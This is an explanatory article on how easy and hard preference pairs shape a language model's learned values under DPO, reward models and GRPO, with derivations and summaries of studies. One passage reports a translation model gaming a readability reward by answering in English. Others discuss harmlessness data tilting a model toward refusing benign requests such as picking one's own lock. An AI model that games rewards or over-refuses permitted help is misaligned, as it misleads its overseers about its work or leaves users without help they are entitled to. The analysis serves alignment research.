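# How Uneven Comparison Difficulty in Preference Data Affects the Values a Model Learns

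## What makes one preference comparison harder than another?

Preference data record which of two responses to the same request a judge thought better. Developers use them to shape the behavior of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models first learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, so a freshly trained model may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training makes the model a useful assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers and a verdict on each pair. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.

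In preference tuning, some pairs have an obviously better response, while others are harder to judge because the choice depends on a subtle difference. Developers also collect separate datasets for objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and the proportion of easy to hard pairs differs between them. When developers train a model on all of these datasets together, the objective with the easier pairs might influence the model more or less than they intended.

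### From a comparison to a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A developer gathers prompts, has one or more models answer them, and asks a judge to compare the answers. The judge may be a paid person or another model. In the public dataset *UltraFeedback* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt. It sees all four at once when giving the detailed ratings, so that it can hold them to the same standard. Dataset builders then choose a higher-scored response and reject a lower-scored one. The difference between the two scores is the rating gap. Standard training ignores this gap, so it treats a pair with scores of 10 and 2 the same as a pair with scores of 7 and 6.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise choice is simple but may hide the intensity of the preference.

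To learn from such choices one needs a theory of how they come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r$ gives each response a score, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change them.

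A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. The usual way to build one, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The main language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

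Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate scorer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. The penalized practice problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turn that equation around and the score becomes $\beta$ times the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down:

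$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The function $s$ replaces the reward model's score, and the difference $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ is the model margin. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response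 and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The margin also determines how strongly a pair affects the weight update at each step.

### Comparisons in the training of 2026

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it used human comparisons to train a reward model, which then guided the rest of training. Comparisons now play a smaller role. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast from mid-2026, Lambert and Timbers review the published recipes of the leading open models and find that DPO has almost disappeared. The Allen Institute for AI still uses it for OLMo 3, but most other developers build preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning, and even there reward models are no longer the main target. Lambert guesses that synthetic data now play a much bigger part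 than human judgments.

Public research on difficulty relies heavily on pairs that a model judged or that nobody judged, probably in part because human data is expensive. According to the online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, good human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage of OLMo 3 has 125,000 pairs labeled only by model size, where a large model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations.

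Developers still use preference comparisons where programs cannot check the answer. As Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, preferences "are what we reach for when there is no right answer". Tone, tact and the handling of moral questions are such cases, so the remaining comparisons bear on values more than most training data do. Developers can also avoid mixing objectives. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used different reward models for helpfulness and safety, and several developers in 2026 train specialist models separately before merging them, partly because capabilities trade off against each other when one run covers everything.

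### Four things called difficulty

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison is hard when the two responses have close scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions about annotators that this requires. Each response has a single true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias, and always picks the response that looks better to them. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, these assumptions give exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Disagreement among annotators then indicates only that the true scores are close.

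The word "standard" fixes the spread of the biases. If the spread is instead some number $b$, the probability becomes $\sigma\big((r_1 - r_2)/b\big)$. Erratic judges of a large difference can then produce the same votes as careful judges of a small one, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the votes. Test theory uses the term "discrimination" for how sharply an answer depends on the thing being measured. People also break the model's assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and to annotators who want different things. They note that we can't work out the mixture of annotators from pairwise choices alone.

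A comparison can be hard to judge in at least two ways and hard to learn from in two more. An invented pair of responses for each shows how they differ.

*A small true difference in quality* doesn't always make a comparison hard. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and one response reads "The capital is Paris" while the other reads "The capitol is Paris". The misspelling barely affects quality, but every annotator picks the correct spelling, and a weak model can learn the distinction from a single word.

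A comparison can be hard because annotators disagree or make mistakes. Suppose a man asks whether to tell his dying father a painful family secret, and one response urges him to speak while the other urges silence. Annotators may feel strongly about the choice but split evenly. Any model can tell such different responses apart, but the labels give it no consistent preference to learn. Careless clicking also produces inconsistent labels, although in that case there is a right answer that some annotators missed.

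*A distinction beyond the model.* A prompt asks for 4,817 times 3,926. One response gives the correct answer, 18,911,542, and the other gives 18,921,542. Annotators with calculators will all choose the first. A small model that cannot multiply can tell which response is better only from the label, so it can memorize this pair without learning anything that helps with the next one.

A comparison is harder for a model when surface cues don't show which response is better. For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. One response advises against it because of the risk of bleeding, and the other says it is fine. Pharmacists agree at once that the first is better, and the model already knows about the risk. But both responses are three polite sentences long, so the model can't choose by length, tone or layout and has to use what it knows.

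The last two kinds are easy to confuse because a surface cue can hide a lack of ability. Rewriting the wrong product in baby talk makes the multiplication pair trivial, and the model will prefer the right answer without having learned any multiplication.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, released by the data-tools company Argilla, and ranked the pairs by how difficult they were for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the three easiest, the rejected response is full of written-out giggles and bounces, while the chosen one answers soberly. The pairs around the point where the model began to struggle include a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. The labels on the very hardest pairs look wrong. In one, a gushing answer is preferred to a plain and correct "Yes." Because the style rejected in the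 easiest pairs is preferred in some of the hardest, a model that had learned to avoid gushing would get those hard pairs wrong, and its errors would reveal little about how subtle the comparisons were.

### What the usual measures capture

Researchers have several ways to put a number on difficulty, and each one picks up a different mixture of the four kinds.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it mainly captures |
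|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | Subtract the judge's two scores, before any training | A small difference in quality, as that judge sees it |
| Annotator agreement | Ask several people about the same pair | Disagreement and error |
| Reward-model gap | Score both responses with a separate reward model | A small difference in quality, colored by that model's own habits |
| Validation loss | Train on other pairs, then compute the DPO loss on this one | Distinctions beyond the model, missing or misleading cues, wrong labels |
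| The model's own DPO margin | Read it off the model at some point in training | The same mixture as validation loss, at that moment |

Annotator agreement would be the natural way to separate a close call from a divisive one, but it is rarely available. Sun and colleagues observe that reward modeling usually compares each response only once. Public chatbot leaderboards collect far more comparisons. One had 1.7 million among 130 models, with each model appearing in more than 26,000.

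The rating gap is easy to compute because the scores already exist. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plots it for about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and for the Argilla set, and reports that about half the pairs in each have a gap below 1.0 on a scale that runs to 10. The paper's counts for UltraFeedback suggest that this half includes gaps of exactly 1.0, since 18,653 pairs fall under 1.0 and 30,653 under 1.5. Either way, narrow gaps are common. In one pair with a wide gap, a response explaining that hyenas have no chloroplasts scores 10, and one that says they have about a hundred scores 2. Other pairs are tied. In one of these, two rewritten sentences that differ only in "into" and "to" both score 8, but the dataset still labels one as preferred. The label in a tie cannot have come from the rating, and it may be arbitrary.

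Measuring difficulty by validation loss takes more work. Gao and colleagues first measured the "learned step", the point in training after which the model's margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty depends largely on the pair rather than on the particular training run. Tracking every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers split the dataset in half, trained on one half, computed the loss on the other, and averaged over three such splits. This average validation loss correlated with the learned step at about 0.92 to 0.93.

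It is less clear what that loss measures. It partly reflects wrong labels, but when Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40 percent of the Argilla pairs, those pairs still harmed training. It also partly reflects the model's ability. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one, so some pairs that are too hard for a small model are useful to a larger one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead treats pairs with a small DPO margin as hard. That takes less compute but doesn't separate the causes any better.

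The evidence conflicts on whether the rating gap can stand in for validation loss, which takes more work to measure. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels by validation loss and found that the levels overlapped heavily in both rating gap and reward-model gap. Pang and colleagues report that the rating gap correlates clearly with both the reward-model gap and validation loss, and conclude that it is an adequate substitute. However, they call both correlations positive, while the correlation with validation loss should be negative, since a wide gap and a low loss are both supposed to indicate an easy pair. Until this is resolved, a finding about pairs with narrow rating gaps can't be assumed to apply to pairs with high validation loss. Text similarity is no substitute either, because Pang and colleagues found that wider rating gaps went with responses that were more alike according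 to a text-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together.

### Values, and the question of influence

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a model's "values" as the positions that underlie its responses to prompts that call for a judgment and not just a fact, such as "Should we stop immigration?" They asked each model 550 such questions on 11 topics, five times each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

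A position that a model learns matters more if it carries over to questions outside the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on opinion-survey questions, varied the share of answers that came from one of two demographic groups, and then tested the models on both the training questions and new ones. On the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On the new questions, their answers shifted in the same direction but less, and the effect leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70 percent of the training answers. Testing only on the training questions would therefore have overstated how much the models' positions had shifted in general. For mixed datasets, it makes sense to define a model's learned values as what it does, and which positions it takes, on prompts outside its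 training data.

By this definition, a model may learn no values from an easy pair. The value gap between two responses is how far they differ in the values they express, and the hyena pair has a value gap of zero despite a rating gap of eight points. Bhatia and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses in standard preference datasets express nearly the same spread of positions.

Suppose a developer combines two datasets of equal size. In the harmlessness set, most pairs compare a refusal with a plainly dangerous answer. In the helpfulness set, most pairs compare two decent answers, one slightly more thorough than the other. After training, someone locked out of their own house asks the model how to pick the lock. Does the model lean toward refusing because the harmlessness pairs were easier?

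Hard pairs can affect training in different ways. The pairs about the dying father push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out over many annotators, whereas the warfarin pairs all push it the same way, toward something it can learn. Two simpler answers treat difficulty as a single quantity. One is that easy pairs dominate because their labels are reliable and push the model in a consistent direction, so it learns them early and applies the lesson to new prompts. The other is that hard pairs dominate because the loss on a pair is close to zero once the model has a wide margin on it, while pairs the model still gets wrong continue to change it.

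## Do easy pairs or hard pairs pull harder on the model during training?

Easy pairs tend to pull harder at the start of training and hard pairs later on. The reason lies in the gradient of the loss, which determines the direction and size of each change to the weights. Take one preference pair with model margin $m$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and the slope of that loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so by the chain rule the pair pushes them by

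$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell \;=\; \sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the margin. The factor $\nabla_\theta m$ is easiest to picture when the score is a weighted sum of features. A feature is any property of a response that the model represents as a number, such as its length or how firmly it refuses. Let $v$ be the weights on the features, and let $\delta$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Then $m = v\cdot\delta$, and the push is $\sigma(-m)\,\delta$. A large network isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, but it behaves like one while its weights stay close to their starting values. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for DPO and gets the same expression multiplied by $\beta$.

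In DPO, every margin is zero at the start, so every pair begins with a weight of 1/2, regardless of its rating gap. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, describes the weight as a measure of how wrongly the model currently orders the two responses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting "a form of implicit hard-example mining", since training concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. Training also concentrates on mislabeled pairs. The weight rises toward 1 as the margin becomes more negative, reaching 0.95 at a margin of −3, so a mislabeled pair gets close to the largest possible weight if the model has already learned the right preference.

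### How far apart the two responses lie

Two pairs with the same margin can produce gradients of very different sizes, because $\delta$ may be large for one and small for the other. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this in reward models in *When Distance Distracts*. Among pairs on which the model was about equally wrong, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses in the network's last layer. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs, in which a correct program may differ from a broken one by a single line, had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. The responses in safety pairs, often a refusal and a harmful answer, were much farther apart.

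Xie and colleagues then divided each pair's contribution by its distance, relative to a running average. They trained two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Across the four runs, reasoning accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, while safety accuracy changed by −1 to +3 points. Since they changed only the weighting, the gain suggests that far-apart pairs had been limiting how much the models learned from close ones.

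A pair with a wide rating gap is easy by that measure, but it may still push the model only weakly. In Pang and colleagues' data, the two texts in such pairs were more alike than in pairs with narrow gaps, although texts that are alike aren't necessarily close inside a reward model.

### Two objectives with labels of unequal reliability

A small example shows how the weight and the feature difference combine. Suppose objectives A and B have one feature each and equally many pairs. In every pair the two responses differ by one unit on the relevant feature. In A's dataset the annotators choose the response with more of the feature 95 percent of the time, and in B's dataset 60 percent of the time. If $v$ is the current weight on a feature and $p$ is the share of labels that agree with it, the average push is

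$$p\,\sigma(-v) - (1-p)\,\sigma(v) \;=\; p - \sigma(v)$$

The average push per pair is the share of labels that favor the feature minus the probability the model assigns to such a label. At the start, $v = 0$ and $\sigma(v) = 0.5$, so A's push is 0.45 and B's is 0.10. B would need 4.5 times as many pairs as A to match A's first push. Every pair in both groups starts with a weight of 1/2, but 40 percent of B's pairs push the wrong way and cancel most of the push from the other 60 percent.

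Training stops changing $v$ when $\sigma(v) = p$, which means that $v$ equals the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.94 for A and 0.41 for B. A model with these weights predicts exactly the label frequencies in the data, so the course of training has not biased either value. A's preference is stronger because its annotators agreed more.

By that point B's pairs have much larger gradients than A's, with an average weight of 0.48 compared with 0.095. Yet B isn't gaining influence, because the gradients from its pairs now cancel completely. A large gradient on a hard pair may therefore reflect only noisy labels.

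Pairs that are hard because their responses lie close together, by contrast, push more weakly at first but can later push harder than easy pairs. Suppose the developer's harmlessness and helpfulness sets both have labels that are 75 percent reliable, but the harmlessness responses lie three times as far apart on their feature. This makes the push on the weight three times as strong and each change in the weight count three times as much toward the margin, so the harmlessness margin starts to grow nine times as fast. When it reaches 1.0, the helpfulness margin is only 0.28, although both would eventually settle at 1.10. At that point the helpfulness pairs give the stronger push, about 0.18 against 0.06, and their margin catches up if training continues.

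Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, looked for the early lead in an actual language model. They used lists of statements that fit or contradict a persona, such as "risk seeking", and trained Llama-2-7B with DPO to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say each one. For behavior $i$, let $b_i$ be the average representation of the fitting statements minus that of the contradicting ones. Im and Li prove that, if training changes only the output layer, the first update on a mixture of behaviors is proportional to the average of these differences, $\bar b$. They then define a priority level for each behavior:

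$$P_i = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\lVert\bar b\rVert\,\lVert b_*\rVert}$$

Here $b_*$ is the longest of the differences. If two behaviors use unrelated features, each one's priority is proportional to the square of its difference's length, which matches the factor of nine above. If their directions partly oppose each other, the weaker behavior can have a negative priority, and the first update makes the model worse at it.

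When Im and Li trained two behaviors together, the loss fell faster for the one with the higher priority, and the difference in speed grew with the difference in priority. The pattern also appeared when they trained all of the model's weights with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. That division could have removed much of the early lead if the behaviors had used separate weights. Im and Li trained for only one pass through the data, so their loss curves show which behavior the model learned faster but not whether the slower one would have caught up. They also used yes-or-no answers, which are far simpler than the long responses in most preference data.

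### Stopping early and keeping the weights small

Developers often train on preference data for only one or two epochs. In the harmlessness and helpfulness example, if training stopped when the harmlessness margin reached 1.0, the model's preference for harmless answers would be more than three times as strong as its preference for helpful ones. The labels in the two sets were equally reliable, so the difference comes only from how far apart the responses in each pair were.

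A penalty on large weights can make a difference in pull between easy and hard pairs permanent. If the two responses in a pair lie three times as far apart, the model needs only a third of the weight to reach a given margin, so learning that pair incurs a smaller penalty.

The 95 and 60 percent example gives the opposite result. The feature differences there are the same size, and a penalty shrinks A's preference more than B's. With a penalty of $0.05\,v^2$ on each weight, A's final value falls from 2.94 to 1.43, about half, while B's falls from 0.41 to 0.29. Stopping early also reduces the ratio of A's value to B's, which grows from 4.5 at the start of training to 7.3 at the end. An unfinished run therefore exaggerates the lead of the easy pairs when their responses lie far apart, but understates it when their labels are merely more consistent.

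If the labels are perfectly consistent, the log-odds are infinite, so the margin keeps growing for as long as training lasts. When the developer stops training therefore determines how strong the preference becomes. Perfectly consistent labels may be common, because one judge usually labels each pair once, and a judge model that always picks the response it scores higher is perfectly consistent even on close calls.

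Direct Nash Optimization, a training algorithm, tries to deal with this by filtering the data. In its exact form, it teaches the model how strongly one response beats another. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the practical version instead uses a DPO-style loss and keeps only pairs with a large rating gap. The gap is meant to ensure that the true target is close to 1, as the simpler loss assumes. Ordinary DPO applies the same loss without the filter, so it can turn close calls into confident preferences, which gives hard pairs more influence than they should have.

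### What the model learns if training runs to the end

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley-Terry loss leads to when the data may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. They start from $\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ on prompt $x$ that $y$ wins. They prove that the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

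$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probability is from the recorded one, and it is zero when they are equal. The average is weighted by $\tilde P$, how often the dataset compares each pair of responses. Training thus finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the recorded preferences (a projection), with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

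The balance between easy and hard pairs affects the preferences the model ends up with only when it can't match all the recorded preferences at once. If some setting of the model reproduces them all, every divergence is zero at that setting, so a developer could double the number of easy pairs and, after full training on enough data, get the same preferences.

A model with limited capacity might not learn both preferences. Suppose the model in the earlier example can learn only one of the two features, A (95 percent) or B (60 percent), and must guess at random on the other. Leaving A unlearned adds 0.495 to the loss per A pair, while leaving B unlearned adds 0.020 per B pair. The model would learn A unless B had about 25 times as many pairs. This advantage is much larger than A's 4.5 to 1 advantage in the first push, because the loss from ignoring a preference grows roughly with the square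 of its distance from 50 percent.

A conflict over one feature has a similar effect. Suppose A's annotators prefer the response with more of a feature 95 percent of the time, and B's prefer the one with less of it 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of pairs, the response with more of the feature wins 67.5 percent of all comparisons, and the model learns log-odds of 0.73 in A's favor. B would again need 4.5 times as many pairs as A to cancel A's preference completely. A model that can tell A's prompts from B's can learn a separate preference for each kind, so the compromise would mainly affect new prompts that could belong to either, such as the question about picking a lock.

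Real datasets seem to conflict in this indirect way more than through contradictory labels. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) finds that the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, share less than 1 percent of their prompts and contain no pairs with flipped labels.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that a rigid model can go wrong even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Their example has three responses with true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, the first usually wins, so DPO raises the number and makes the best response less likely. When the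 other two pairings are equally rare, this happens once the common pairing is about 3.7 times as frequent as each of them. The second and third responses have the widest gap in true score and are the easiest to tell apart, but the more frequent comparison has more influence here, so harder pairs can also distort what a model learns.

### Margins, connectivity and limited data

A reward model may also go wrong because its finite dataset contains too few comparisons of the right kind. Pukdee and colleagues find that how accurately the model ranks new responses depends on two properties. One is the true margin, which is the difference between the responses' true scores. If the model's estimate of the margin is off by 1, it still ranks the pair correctly when the true margin is 2, but it can reverse the order when the true margin is 0.5.

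The other is connectivity, which measures whether the training comparisons can reveal the differences that matter on the test. Suppose a safety dataset never compares a blunt refusal with a tactful one. Two reward models could agree on every training pair and still rank those refusals in opposite orders. Connectivity is low when that is possible. The two properties appear together in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for any threshold $k$:

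$$\text{Accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{true margin}| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D\cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ depends on the complexity of the model and falls as the dataset grows.

In an artificial task with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues stretched the smallest margins without changing the ranking. This improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons. They also varied the quality of the rejected responses. When these were almost always bad or almost always good, connectivity was low and accuracy was poor. A dataset full of very easy pairs may therefore have large margins but teach the model little about how to rank responses between the very good and the very bad.

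They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

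SHP has the smallest margins, yet it beats the two datasets that emphasize safety. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity with the test. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. They trained on each dataset separately, so the results don't show how the properties interact in a mixture. The results do suggest that safety pairs with wide margins can dominate training on a mixture without teaching the model much about general requests.

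### When an easy feature and a hard one share a pair

So far each pair has involved one feature, but in practice the chosen response may be better in two ways, one obvious and one subtle. If the obvious feature alone brings the margin to 3, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The subtle feature then gets about a tenth of its original training signal, and the model may never learn it.

Researchers knew of this effect before preference tuning became common. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. It proved that this happens in a simplified network when the features have unequal strength and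 the same examples contain both. The proof is for classification, but its loss has the same logistic form as the pairwise loss.

In one demonstration, a network had to separate two groups of points. A slight shift of the points made horizontal position alone enough to tell the groups apart, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimizer, and a penalty on large weights didn't help. A penalty on large *outputs* helped by keeping the easy feature from driving the loss so close to zero.

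In a mixed dataset, one feature can starve another only if both appear in the same examples. If the harmlessness and helpfulness sets have separate prompts and separate features, learning from one leaves the weights on the other's pairs unchanged. Starvation becomes possible when a feature learned from the harmlessness set also distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones in the helpfulness set. For example, a model may learn from the harmlessness set to prefer a cautious tone. If the better answers in the helpfulness set are also more cautious, the model can fit those pairs by tone, which leaves little training signal for learning to prefer thoroughness.

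### When developers add the scores together

A developer can avoid joint training by fitting a separate reward model for each objective and adding the scores during reinforcement learning. Uneven difficulty can still matter, because easy comparisons tend to produce more widely spread scores. In the 95 and 60 percent example, the learned weights were 2.94 and 0.41. If the scored responses vary equally on both features, A's scores have about seven times the spread of B's.

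*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, combines several rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds up the rewards for each response. From each total, it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. When the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For A and B the correlations would be 0.99 and 0.14, so the advantage would depend almost entirely on A.

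Ichihara and colleagues saw this in English-to-Japanese translation, where they rewarded both accuracy and readability, and the readability score varied more. With a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model answered in English and scored 0.99 on readability because the answer contained no difficult Japanese words. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them kept both scores at or slightly above their starting values. A GPT judge preferred the results to the original model's in 69 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for ordinary GRPO. With two other models, ordinary GRPO still did better than the original model, so a difference in spread between rewards doesn't always do this much damage.

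Standardizing may also be wrong. B's scores may have a narrow spread because people care little about the feature, or because the annotators were careless. Standardizing would correct for careless annotation, but if people do care little, it would exaggerate how much they care. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of each dataset's scale.

Standardizing each objective's rewards separately can also create a new imbalance. The pairwise loss gives a pair less weight as the model learns it, but standardized rewards have no similar reduction. If 95 percent of responses in a group already satisfy an easy objective, dividing by the small standard deviation gives each failure an advantage of −4.4. For an objective that half of the responses satisfy, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

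In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce an objective's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. They trained models on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for easier goals such as brevity. Their method improved correctness over separate standardization alone in 12 of 15 comparisons. They trained each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

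A reward with little spread can also slow learning when it is the only reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time a language model needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards its own responses receive, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This minimum applies even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, because the scores can be in the right order and still differ very little.

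To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order, which left a variance of 0.11. Over six epochs, this reward model improved a model of 2.8 billion parameters much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one that ranked only 66 percent of the model's responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Across the reward models, the improvement in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The advantage of the less accurate reward models may not last, because long training on an inaccurate reward model can lower true quality. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, amplifies the updates, so the result may apply less directly to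 GRPO.

Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so easy pairs in a dataset don't guarantee a strong pull at this stage. A harmlessness reward model may give refusals and dangerous answers very different scores. But if the language model already refuses nearly every dangerous request, its responses will all score about the same, and the reward will change it little. On the question about picking a lock, it may refuse in some attempts and help in others. The harmlessness scores would then vary widely and could easily outweigh a helpfulness reward learned from close comparisons.

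## Within one dataset, do models learn more from easy pairs or from hard ones?

In most experiments that vary difficulty within one dataset, models learn more from easy pairs, but in one that measures difficulty differently, they learn more from hard pairs. The experiments usually sort the pairs by difficulty, train copies of the same model on different parts of the ranking, and compare how well the copies answer new prompts.

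The most common test is AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests. A judge model compares the trained model's answer to each request with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the test also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

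### Experiments that favor easy pairs

Gao and colleagues, who measure difficulty by validation loss, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO on UltraFeedback and on the smaller Argilla set. They compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50 or 60 percent in random order. In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. Mixing random pairs into every batch to make the change in data less sudden didn't prevent the decline, and neither did changing the learning rate. Models trained on the easy pairs did about equally well whether those pairs were sorted or shuffled, so the benefit of the easy subset came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

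Selective DPO ranks the pairs by difficulty, using the helper models that measured validation loss, then trains the main model on the easiest part. Trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a win rate of 28.9 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for ordinary DPO on the full set. Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 25.3 percent, compared with 15.5 percent. Length-controlled win rates also rose, from 15.1 to 27.1 percent for Mistral and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for Llama. Keeping too few pairs lowered the results.

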